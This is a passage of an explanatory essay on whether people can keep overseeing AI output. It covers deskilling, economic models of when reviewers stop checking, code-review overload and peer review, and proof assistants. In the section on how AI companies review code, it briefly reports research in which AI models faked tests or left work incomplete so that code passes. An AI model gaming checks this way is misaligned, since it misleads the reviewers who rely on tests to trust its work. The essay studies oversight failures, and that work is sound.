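Two other studies often come up in this debate, but neither measured checking. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays and, according to Zhou's summary, found the lowest engagement among those using ChatGPT. The study is a preprint, and its result could simply reflect that people's brains are less busy composing sentences when a machine composes them. A writer could in principle use the saved effort to scrutinize the draft. Brain activity during writing doesn't show whether someone would spot a false claim in the essay a week later.

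Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed knowledge workers, who reported putting less mental effort into their work when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin caution that such surveys are observational and may not show what AI causes. People may turn to AI for tasks they already considered easy. They could also put in less effort without losing skill.

Low effort still matters if it lasts for years, because skills weaken without practice. To show this weakening, researchers would have to test how well the same people work without AI, and preferably how well they find planted errors, before and after a long period of AI use.

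### Can people check work they could not do?

One view is that people can check work they couldn't do themselves. An editor can find a flaw in an argument without being able to write the book. In the benefits office, a clerk who has never decided a claim can compare the AI's income figure with the payslip. If all checking were like this, staff could forget how to decide claims and still be able to check the AI's work.

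The other view starts from omissions. Suppose the AI summarizes the file of a couple who both work and have two small children. It lists their wages and rent correctly but leaves out childcare, which the program lets them deduct. An experienced clerk notices, because families like this nearly always pay for childcare, and finds the receipt in the file. A clerk without that experience sees only true statements and may miss the omission. To notice that something is missing, a person has to know what should be there, and people have mostly learned that by doing the work.

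The programming experiment fits a compromise between these views. People who had used AI were not far behind at reading code, but they were much worse at working out why it failed. This comparison by skill was exploratory, so it needs repeating. In a conceptual paper, *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that an old skill may survive as "diagnostic knowledge". For example, a doctor need not calculate every figure by hand but has to understand enough to notice when one is clinically implausible.

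Trainees might be able to learn that knowledge directly, for example by examining hundreds of faulty AI summaries instead of writing their own, but none of these studies tested this. Until one does, an institution can reasonably assume that its staff will keep the ability to catch errors visible in the output, but it should be much less confident that they will keep the ability to catch omissions.

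### The cases that beginners learned on

Institutions usually automate their simplest cases first, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did with death benefits, and leave the harder ones to staff. This is sensible while the staff are experienced. But beginners have traditionally started with the simple cases, and a new employee who sees only the exceptions can't learn what an ordinary case looks like. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, describes how trainees who monitor a system instead of doing the work lose repetition, correction, and the consolidation that turns both into a dependable skill.

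Suppose a new clerk learns to judge claims well only after deciding 1,200 routine ones, with a senior colleague correcting the mistakes. At 100 claims a month, this takes a year. If the AI takes over 80% of routine claims, leaving the clerk 20 a month, it takes five years unless the office sets aside extra claims for practice. Turnover among asylum decision-makers suggests that few clerks may stay that long.

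The effect on checking would arrive gradually. Take the earlier example in which the AI makes 300 errors a month and staff check all its decisions. Imagine that the office has 40 experienced reviewers who catch 60% of the errors put before them. Each year 10% of the remaining experienced reviewers leave, and the office replaces them with newcomers who catch 20% and, in the worst case, never improve:

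| | Experienced reviewers | Average detection rate | Errors seen | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI arrives | 40 | 60% | 180 | 120 |
| After 5 years | 24 | 44% | 131 | 169 |
| After 10 years | 14 | 34% | 102 | 198 |

The office always has 40 reviewers and checks every decision, and the AI's performance does not change. But the number of errors that reviewers find falls steadily, just as it would if the AI were improving. A trial lasting a few months would not reveal this decline, however many claims the office delegated.

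Managers might not notice the problem in their trainees' work either. Yao observes that institutions have long treated a good essay or case note as evidence that its author understands the subject, but it is no longer good evidence when AI can produce one. Lost competence can at first look like improvement, because reports are cleaner and decisions faster. Senior colleagues would need another way to find out what a beginner understands. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) similarly argues that mentors matter more now that generative AI has disrupted Google Summer of Code, a program that introduces newcomers to open-source software.

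People have predicted this loss of skill more often than they have measured it. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if AI agents took part in 2,078 office tasks. "Capability erosion", which covers the loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee the system, made up 21.3% of the scenarios. Most of these involved agents that assist workers rather than replace them. Forty-five workers who rated a sample from their own occupations found the scenarios plausible overall, but their ratings don't measure how often such losses occur.

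Experience with outsourcing is still a better guide than experience with AI to what happens when institutions stop employing experts altogether. In Britain and Italy, contractors ended up with the knowledge that agencies needed to judge the contractors' work. An agency can bring the work back in-house only if it can still hire people with the right skills, which is harder if every other agency has stopped training them too.

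### Skills that nobody needed back

People have given up many skills to machines without regretting it. Hardly anyone can still navigate by the stars or calculate with logarithm tables. In a published letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) compare AI to calculators and autopilots, and argue that such changes are better seen as "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps may pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is unavailable, working poorly or misleading.

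People with calculators could safely forget long division as long as they remembered how to estimate. A calculator always gives the same answer to the same calculation, and nearly all its wrong answers come from someone pressing the wrong key. Anyone with a rough idea of the right answer can catch these mistakes. An AI that summarizes case files can summarize the same file in different ways, and its summary may show no sign of an error.

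Autopilots are a less comfortable comparison, because pilots sometimes have to take over. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that too much automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. This supports Bainbridge's worry about taking over, but it is weaker evidence about checking, since a pilot who has become clumsy at flying by hand may still notice at once that the autopilot is heading the wrong way.

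Whether a lost skill matters therefore depends on what people still need it for. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that if the AI finds more cancers than doctors ever did, one might ask "who cares" whether the doctors could manage alone. But the same expert warned that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. Accepting the loss of skill is reasonable if somebody can still notice when the AI's performance drops. A small group of specialists, rather than every doctor, could maintain the skill, provided that they regularly see ordinary cases and that others listen to them.

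Clerks in the benefits office can safely forget how to add up payslips by hand, because software does this reliably and anyone can repeat the sum. But while the AI still leaves things out, they need to remember what a typical family's file contains. If omissions became extremely rare, losing that knowledge would do very little harm in an ordinary month. The harm would come when the rules changed or a new kind of claimant turned up, and by then the clerks who would have noticed what was missing might have retired.

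## When does it become rational to stop checking?

A clerk who still knows how to find an AI's errors may decide that looking for them isn't worth the effort. Huang and colleagues model this decision as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. In their basic model, some people stop checking when their institution would want them to continue, even though nobody is lazy or trusts the AI too much.

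### The clerk's choice

A clerk in the benefits office either decides each claim by hand or delegates it to the AI. A clerk who delegates also chooses a level of effort s, between 0 and 1, to put into checking.

In the paper's default example, a correct decision is worth 8 points to the clerk and a wrong one costs 6, so 14 points depend on getting it right. The clerk alone gets 75% of claims right. The AI gets 65% right and costs nothing to run. Checking costs s points, and we can let deciding a claim by hand cost 2.5. The detection rate depends on effort:

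φ(s) = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2αs)

α measures how good the clerk is at checking. With α = 1, the clerk finds 50% of the AI's errors at half effort and 67% at full effort, so the second half of the effort adds much less than the first.

A clerk who finds an error redoes the claim by hand, which costs 2.5 points and succeeds 75% of the time. Each error found is therefore worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 points. If p is the AI's accuracy, the net benefit of checking, or verification surplus, is

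surplus = (1 − p) × 8 × φ(s) − s

More effort pays until the last bit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at

s = [√(16α(1 − p)) − 1] ÷ (2α)

If this comes out negative, the best choice is no checking at all. For a clerk with α = 1:

| AI's accuracy | Effort spent on checking | Detection rate | Errors found per 100 claims | Errors undetected per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.68 | 58% | 20 | 15 |
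| 80% | 0.39 | 44% | 9 | 11 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 21% | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 5 |

The clerk stops checking once the AI is more than 93.75% accurate. Claimants are still better off than before, because undetected errors have fallen from 15 per 100 claims to 5. If a rule change later raised the AI's error rate to 15%, a clerk who knew this would start checking again and catch about 35% of the errors. But a clerk who still believed the rate was 5% would check nothing, and so would not discover that it had risen. Huang and colleagues find that clerks who overestimate the AI delegate too much, but in their model this mistaken belief does not change with experience.

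### The institution would stop later

The institution has more at stake than the clerk. In the default example, it gains 14 points from a correct decision, loses 12 from a wrong one, and bears only 30% of the burden of the clerk's effort. Finding an error is therefore worth 18.75 points to the institution (26 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 2.5), while it loses 0.3 points for each unit of checking. With the AI at 95% accuracy, the institution would want the clerk to put in 0.75 units of effort and catch 60% of the errors. It would want checking to stop only if the AI's accuracy were above 99.2%.

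If the institution can see how much effort clerks put into checking, it can reward that effort. Huang and colleagues try a reward of 0.2 points per unit of effort, and find that more kinds of worker check and fewer do worse with AI than without it. For our clerk, the reward raises the accuracy at which checking stops from 93.75% to exactly 95%. Getting the clerk to an effort of 0.75 at 95% accuracy would take a reward of about 0.87 points per unit, or 0.65 points per claim. The institution would not offer that much, because the extra checking is worth only about 0.34 points per claim to it.

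That calculation, however, counts only the value of correcting individual claims. It gives no value to learning the error rate, because the model assumes everyone already knows it. An institution that had to learn its error rate from checks would have a reason to check more. The model also assumes that visible effort is real effort, but a clerk paid for opening files might open them without reading them.

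The cost of checking may also change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power drives down the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and scarce expertise drive up the cost of verifying it, which puts organizations under pressure to deploy AI without verification. If checking cost our clerk twice as much, the accuracy at which it becomes rational to stop checking would drop to 87.5%.

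### Where behavior jumps

Huang and colleagues emphasize abrupt changes in behavior. These occur because, for a given amount of checking, the model assumes that each extra claim delegated brings the clerk the same gain or loss. The clerk therefore delegates every claim if there is a gain and none if there is a loss. A tiny change that turns a loss into a gain moves the clerk from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

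A clerk who is bad at checking (α = 0.1) gives up ten percentage points of accuracy by delegating to the 65% accurate AI, and so loses 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 points per claim. The clerk does every claim by hand if each takes 1.3 points of effort, but delegates them all and checks none if each takes 1.5. In the second case, errors rise from 25 to 35 per 100 claims, and the clerk gains 0.1 points per claim while the institution loses 2.15.

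A better AI can do the same damage. If its accuracy rises to 70%, the clerk whose claims take 1.3 points also starts delegating everything, because the accuracy lost by delegating is now worth only 0.7 points. Errors then rise from 25 to 30 per 100 claims.

A slight improvement at checking can also lead a clerk to delegate. When α rises from 0.35 to 0.36, a clerk who spends 1 point on each claim done by hand switches from doing every claim by hand to delegating them all with substantial checking. Accuracy falls from 75% to about 74%.

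In all these jumps, the clerk switches between doing the work and delegating it. Among clerks who already delegate, checking falls gradually to zero as the AI improves, as in the table above. It stops suddenly only if we also assume that a little checking finds almost nothing. This seems plausible for omissions, which a quick look rarely reveals. Huang and colleagues test a detection function of this kind, φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs²). With the other numbers unchanged and α = 1, our clerk makes a full effort and catches 63% of errors when the AI is 80% accurate, but checks nothing when it is 81% accurate.

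An office with many clerks might not see such a sudden drop. Clerks differ in skill and claims differ in difficulty, so people would stop at different times and the office's average would decline gradually. Huang and colleagues find that varying the difficulty of tasks smooths the boundaries, as does adding a cost that rises with the share of work delegated. A change that reaches everyone at once could still cause a sudden drop. If the office replaced its 65% accurate AI with a 95% accurate one overnight, every clerk with α up to 1 would stop checking together.

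### Limited time and attention

To represent overload, Huang and colleagues give the worker a budget for doing and checking work:

share done by hand × cost by hand + share delegated × cost of checking ≤ budget

With a budget of 0.6 points per claim, workers who need more than that to decide a claim can't decide every claim by hand. Some who would have avoided the AI now delegate to it without checking, because they don't have time to do all the work themselves and are too poor at checking for checking to be worthwhile. As a result, AI worsens results for a wider range of workers.

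Clerks who want to check also run out of time. Our clerk with α = 1 wants to spend 0.68 on checking the 65% accurate AI. With a budget of 0.2, the detection rate falls from 58% to 29% and undetected errors rise from 15 to 25 per 100 claims. Real offices may do worse, because the model's budget excludes the time needed to redo claims in which clerks find errors.

The extension treats overload as a fixed shortage of time and doesn't include a backlog, so it can't produce the kind of collapse that Rudolph and Repenning described.

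### When checking less makes people worse at it

Huang and colleagues treat α, a clerk's skill at checking, as fixed and leave out learning and deskilling. Skill at checking plausibly fades without practice. If it does, a clerk who checks less becomes less able to check, which makes checking even less worthwhile. In the worked example, checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate exceeds 1 ÷ (16α), which is 6.25% for a clerk with α = 1 and 21% for one with α = 0.3.

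Suppose the AI improves, the clerk stops checking for some years, and α falls to 0.3. Then the AI gets worse again:

| | AI's error rate | Clerk's α | Detection rate | Errors undetected per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 20% | 1 | 44% | 11 |
| After the improvement | 5% | 1 | 0% | 5 |
| Years later, after the AI gets worse | 20% | 0.3 | 0% | 20 |

The AI's error rate has returned to its starting level, but the clerk has not resumed checking. Even if a manager announced the new rate, the clerk would not resume, because the clerk now finds too few errors per hour to make checking worthwhile. The fall to 0.3 is invented, and with a smaller loss of skill the clerk would still do some checking.

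Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyze a similar loop, though their model concerns skill at the task itself. Skill and delegation both run from 0 to 1:

change in skill = skill × (1 − skill) × [(1 − delegation) × (1 − skill) − decay × delegation × skill]

change in delegation = speed × delegation × (1 − delegation) × [(1 − skill)² − (1 − AI's skill)²]

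In the paper's model, people learn from the tasks they do and forget through the tasks they delegate, and they delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them. Over time, everyone ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything, except those who start exactly on the boundary. With the default settings, if a person and the AI both start at skill 0.5, the person eventually loses the skill if they start out delegating more than a third of their tasks. If both start at 0.8, the limit is 11%. A better AI lowers the limit at every level of human skill.

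If an institution fixes the share of work people delegate, the tipping point disappears. Skill then settles at a single level, two-thirds if people delegate 20% of tasks and one-third if they delegate half. So the all-or-nothing outcome depends on people adjusting their reliance as they go, and an office can partly control that.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that people who start out less skilled than the AI perform better at first when they use it, but eventually perform worse than if they had never had it. The proof assumes that practice alone eventually makes people perfect, and therefore better than any imperfect AI. If the AI remains better than the best clerk, long-run performance need not suffer, but clerks could still lose the ability to notice the AI's errors.

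### Letting skills go on purpose

Workers in these two models neglect costs that fall on the institution or on their own future. Gan and Gan remove both problems. Their organization bears the full harm of every missed error and foresees the loss of skill. It uses an automated checker that sometimes fails, and decides how much routine work to reserve for unaided practice. In their simulation, a better checker leads the organization to keep less practice:

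| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Averaged over periods when the checker works and periods when it fails, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. Giving up practice is therefore the right decision on average, even though the first organization misses 41.3% of errors when its checker fails. Ensuring that it caught at least half the errors during every failure would raise its costs by about 15%.

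The rapid recovery in the last column depends on somebody noticing the failure, so that the organization starts retraining at once. If the checker got worse without visibly failing, the organization would not know to start. The result also requires that people's skill becomes less valuable as the checker improves. Some tools make skill more valuable, for example by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret, and an organization using them would have a reason to keep its experts in practice.

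### The cognitive integrity threshold

A clerk may also reach a point where no reward or extra time would help. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the *cognitive integrity threshold* as the minimum understanding of a task that someone needs to oversee an AI doing it. The person must be able to test more than whether an output sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognize when a case should go no further. Strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another.

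This cognitive threshold concerns what people can do, whereas the one in the worked example concerns what they choose to do. A clerk well above the cognitive threshold may still sensibly check nothing, while another below it may conscientiously check every claim. Paying the second clerk to check harder would achieve little, so the two cases need different remedies.

Lin and colleagues claim that oversight often collapses abruptly once understanding falls below the threshold. In ordinary cases the AI makes up for what its users no longer understand, so nobody notices the gap until an unusual case requires someone to work out what went wrong. That is a good reason to expect people to discover the loss suddenly, but the ability itself may have been declining steadily for years. Their position paper does not estimate a threshold for any job, but they suggest looking for one by testing people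 without AI. Software engineers could diagnose planted bugs, and clinicians could review charts containing planted errors.

### When a whole community stops learning

A clerk who works through an unusual claim learns the facts of that household and also something about the rules, and colleagues pick up what the clerk learned about the rules in conversation. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to this shared knowledge when an AI supplies the facts of each case.

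In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge specific to the case. People's effort produces both. But nobody is rewarded for adding to the common stock, so when the AI provides specific advice, people put in less effort and the stock grows more slowly. Meanwhile the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date:

next period's knowledge = 1 ÷ [rate of change in the world + 1 ÷ (current knowledge + what people's effort adds)]

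In the basic model, more accurate AI always reduces the long-run stock of general knowledge, but whether the stock can collapse to zero depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. When the stock is small, maintaining it takes effort proportional to its square. People supply effort proportional to the stock raised to half the *elasticity* of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 4, the effort people supply falls faster than the effort needed as the stock shrinks, so a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it. A sufficiently accurate AI then makes the stock collapse from any starting point. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock does not collapse to zero.

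An elasticity of 4 means that effort responds strongly. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that professional standards, such as required years of medical training, make effort less elastic by setting a minimum. Mandatory training and fixed hours may do the same for caseworkers, although fixed hours don't determine how hard they think.

Under a further technical condition, people's long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. A summary from the MIT Stone Center concludes from this that governments should temporarily halt agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, then permanently cap its accuracy. For a benefits office, a cap would mean knowingly giving some claimants worse decisions today. A more attractive option is to help people share what they learn, which in the model raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. Which knowledge gets pooled may matter too.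 In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that AI trained on local or specialized data reliably improves learning, while replacing several such systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.

The collapse result depends heavily on the assumptions that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge and that the AI contributes no general knowledge of its own. When Acemoglu and colleagues let the AI generate some, a positive stock of general knowledge remains even in the worst outcome. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts with no overlapping generations, and argues that including the missing generation would change its conclusions about stability. In an office, senior clerks could slow the loss of general knowledge by teaching newcomers.

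### Data that would test the models

Huang and colleagues use one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays to illustrate how their model could be applied to real data. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. From these figures they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. According to the model, this clinician would have done better to ignore the AI. But to calculate the payoffs, they had to assume that the clinician chose the best amount of checking, so the exercise can't test whether people choose that way. They also excluded the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI reading.

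A direct test would randomly assign staff to AI systems of different known accuracies and measure how much they check. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters came close. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, which is the direction the model predicts, but they did not stop looking. To find out whether checking fades or stops suddenly, researchers could plant errors, vary the time people have, and see whether the first minute of checking catches any of them.

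The feedback between practice and skill takes longer to measure. Huang and Vishnoi predict that people who start on opposite sides of their boundary will grow further apart in both skill and reliance on AI, even if they begin close together. Checking this prediction requires regular tests without AI and records of what each person delegated. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases can distinguish a team that catches half the errors from one that catches 90%, but can't detect the skill lost in a single period. To detect that loss, an office would have to pool results from many people or follow them for a long time.

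## What happens when AI produces more than people can review?

The benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month whether or not it uses AI. But the AI tools that could help software projects, scientific conferences and mathematics journals get through their work also let people send them more.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a simple condition for when reviewers can keep up:

V × L ≤ C

Let V be the number of items that need review in a given period, L the reviewer time each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. If AI raises V and nothing else changes, V × L eventually exceeds C. Reviewers then have to skip some items, which lowers coverage, or spend less time on each, which probably lowers the detection rate.

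Patent offices provide some evidence for the second effect. When a promotion cuts the hours examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid, according to research that Naito cites. The examiners were checking applications, not an AI's output, but they were doing their real jobs with less time, which most of the experiments on AI advice did not test.

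### More code, fewer comments per line

Programmers on shared projects usually submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague can read and comment on before it becomes part of the program. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) used pull request records to study how review has changed in public AI projects. Their sample covers 2,135 repositories (collections of code) from 224 organizations. It includes all the public repositories of 179 AI developers and the AI projects of 45 larger organizations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 through June 2026.

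They tracked 337 regular contributors, who submitted at least five changes in each of the four quarters and averaged at least ten per quarter. The median contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code in early 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183%.

Review coverage stayed fairly high. A change counted as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The share reviewed stayed near 80% for changes with no sign of AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of it. This gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of active contributors instead of their number of changes.

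But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level for changes with no sign of AI, and to 36% for changes with traces of it. A typical contributor submitting nearly three times as much code would therefore have received roughly as many comments as before, or slightly more. This inference is rough because it combines a median for regular contributors with an average for everyone.

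The monthly figures also make it possible to add up the whole sample. These totals leave out a few accounts that submit changes in bulk:

| Changes that a person reviewed | January to March 2024 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 37,000 | 95,000 |
| Average length | 366 lines | 626 lines |
| Comments on specific lines | 54,000 | 108,000 |
| Comments per change | 1.5 | 1.1 |
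| Comments per thousand lines | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Across the sample, reviewers wrote twice as many comments, but on more than four times as much code. Much of the fall in comments per line came from longer changes. The average change was 71% longer, and reviewers left about a fifth fewer comments on each one.

Review fell more steeply for bulk accounts, which Bodkin and colleagues defined as the 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. Their share of all accepted changes rose from 5% to 15%, while the share of their changes that another person reviewed fell from about half to 22%. The fall in review mostly reflects which projects they were working on. In projects that were active in every quarter, the review rate for bulk accounts dipped during the winter but was back to about 46% by the spring of 2026. The researchers did not establish whether these accounts used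 AI.

With the bulk accounts included, review coverage for the whole sample fell only from 76% to 69%, but the number of accepted changes that nobody else had reviewed rose from about 12,000 a quarter to about 46,000.

### What the missing comments could mean

Comments are a poor substitute for measuring the rate at which reviewers catch errors. A reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing to say about it. The line counts also include generated files and files copied from other projects, which few reviewers would comment on. AI review tools, which the researchers tracked separately, may have caught simple mistakes before a colleague looked. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention. They also cite McIntosh and colleagues (2014), who found that participation in code review predicts how many defects turn up after release.

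It is also unclear how much of the decline AI caused. By October 2025, comments per thousand lines on changes with no sign of AI had already fallen to 72% of the early 2024 level, even though the researchers could trace AI in only about 3% of that quarter's changes. By mid-2026 they could trace it in 17%. Both shares are minimums because some tools leave no trace. Contributors with no detected AI use still submitted 2.3 times as much code as before. Some of them were probably using AI, and others may have become more senior, since everyone in the group had been active for more than two years.

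If the detection rate has fallen, the projects might not notice. Suppose that a project accepts 1,000 changes a quarter, that 10% contain a serious error, and that reviewers look at 80% of the changes and catch 60% of the errors in them. They find 48 errors and 52 escape. Then AI raises the number of changes to 2,500, and the hurried reviewers catch only 40%:

| | Errors made | Errors seen | Errors escaped |
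|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes, reviewers catch 60% | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| 2,500 changes, reviewers catch 40% | 250 | 80 | 170 |

In the benefits office, weaker checking reduced the number of errors found. Here, that number rises by two-thirds because there are so many more errors to find. A manager could take the increase as proof that review is working better than ever, even though the number of errors that escape review more than triples.

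### How AI companies review their own code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. One of its employees described days when everything breaks, adding, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code and that his colleagues are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of models' work. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

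These are remarks by a few people, some of whom were trying to warn the public, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. But they fit how the companies describe their own procedures. Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and put Anthropic at the third step, where people manage by exception and automatic reviews act as a guardrail. Anthropic also reported that by August Claude was leading 26% of its research and development work, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

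Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on productivity and on how often people step in to correct an AI agent. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of these figures measures whether staff understand what they approve, and they propose that auditors question staff about it directly. The intervention rate is also ambiguous, like the benefits office's count of errors found, because it falls when people check less as well as when the AI improves.

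Research on supervising AI has often focused on output that is too difficult for experts to judge. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume will overwhelm reviewers long before difficulty does. An engineer may be able to understand any one of the day's 500 changes but not have time to review them all.

Software is easier to check than most other work because programmers can run it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, explain that AI agents do unusually well at software partly because programs can check the agents' output and errors surface quickly. A team can rerun thousands of automated tests after every change without taking up any reviewer's time.

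But a test covers only what somebody thought to test. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A team builds a system that runs many training experiments and automatically sends the best model to other teams. All the system's tests pass, and a colleague reviews every change. Then an auditor asks what happens if an experiment stops early. The team leader says the system leaves that experiment out of the ranking. In fact, the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the finished experiments, so a model that was never fully tested could rank above fully tested ones.

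Tests offer less protection against errors when the AI that writes the code can also change the tests, because it can make the code pass without making it correct. Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which AI models faked tests or left work incomplete.

### Peer review when anyone can submit

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review each paper before publishing it. Anyone can submit a paper, so the organizers don't control how many arrive. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before review) in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Suppose a conference normally gets 10,000 papers and arranges three reviews of each. If all its authors increased their output by that much, it would need about 7,000 to 27,000 more reviews. Requiring every author to review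 papers wouldn't solve this, because the number of authors would stay the same.

Some institutions have started to limit submissions. In 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the main site for preprints in that field, stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. Naito reports that arXiv attributed a surge in submissions largely to people writing with language models. In 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Patent offices face similar pressure. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. This is only one month's data, so the increase may not last.

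Reviewers have also turned to AI. An estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. An organizer who counts three reviews for each paper will still report full coverage, but some papers may have had no careful human reader. AI reviews may be better or worse than a tired researcher's, and counting reviews doesn't measure their quality.

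Other errors got through even though they were easy to catch. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS (another machine-learning conference) and USENIX Security (a computer-security conference) contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. Anyone can look up a reference in a minute, and software can look up thousands, but either nobody checked these references or nobody acted on the result. A made-up reference doesn't prove that a paper's findings are wrong, but reviewers who missed it may also have missed a flaw in an experiment, which takes far longer to find.

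Naito expects this kind of overload to get worse with time. If the load V × L grows by a fixed percentage g each year and capacity stays the same, the time until the load exceeds capacity is

years left = ln(capacity ÷ current load) ÷ ln(1 + g)

If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the problem by only 2.6 years, and even permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by only 11.4 years. Naito concludes that institutions should focus on slowing growth, for example by limiting how much each person can submit, because halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

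That advice suits institutions with plenty of spare capacity, but most overloaded ones have little. A conference with 20% more reviewer time than it needs, facing 30% growth, has about eight months left. Halving the growth rate would give it another seven months, while doubling its reviewers would give it more than two and a half years. On these figures, slowing the growth is the better choice only for an institution that already has more than twice the capacity it needs. (A strict limit that stopped the growth entirely would of course do better than either.)

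The forecast also depends on review capacity growing more slowly than the load. Naito shows that reviewers never fall behind if their capacity grows by a fixed percentage each year that is at least as high as the load's growth rate. He doubts that hiring, training or better tools can achieve this, but he describes his condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. He also excludes fields where a mechanical check can establish whether an answer is right.

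### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematics is the clearest example of such a field, though it had a reviewing problem long before AI. *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes long, specialized proofs that few people are qualified and willing to check carefully. The post predicted that AI would soon be able to translate well-written proofs into a form a computer can check, which would leave referees more time to judge whether a result deserves publication.

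Ordinary refereeing can fail badly. A journal published an article that claimed to settle P versus NP, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) argue that the article falls far short of a proof because it makes an unjustified assumption about every possible algorithm for a certain problem.

A *proof assistant* makes it much harder to slip in an assumption like that. In Lean, the most widely discussed one, a person or an AI writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier results and a short list of basic assumptions, or axioms. Anyone whose proof relied on a doubtful assumption would have to prove it or openly add it to the axioms.

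This greatly reduces how much people have to read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, runs to 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem fits in a sentence: if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. To check that Anthropic proved the right theorem, a mathematician only has to read the formal version of that sentence and the definitions it uses. In Naito's terms, L depends on the length of the statement and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

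Reading a theorem's formal statement still matters when Lean has verified the proof. Gasarch (2026) explains in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that somebody may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the one intended. For example, if a formal definition of an algorithm accidentally allowed unlimited work in a single step, every problem would have a fast algorithm, and Lean would correctly verify a proof of this useless fact. Gasarch also links to a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that a Lean formalization does not match the proof written in ordinary language.

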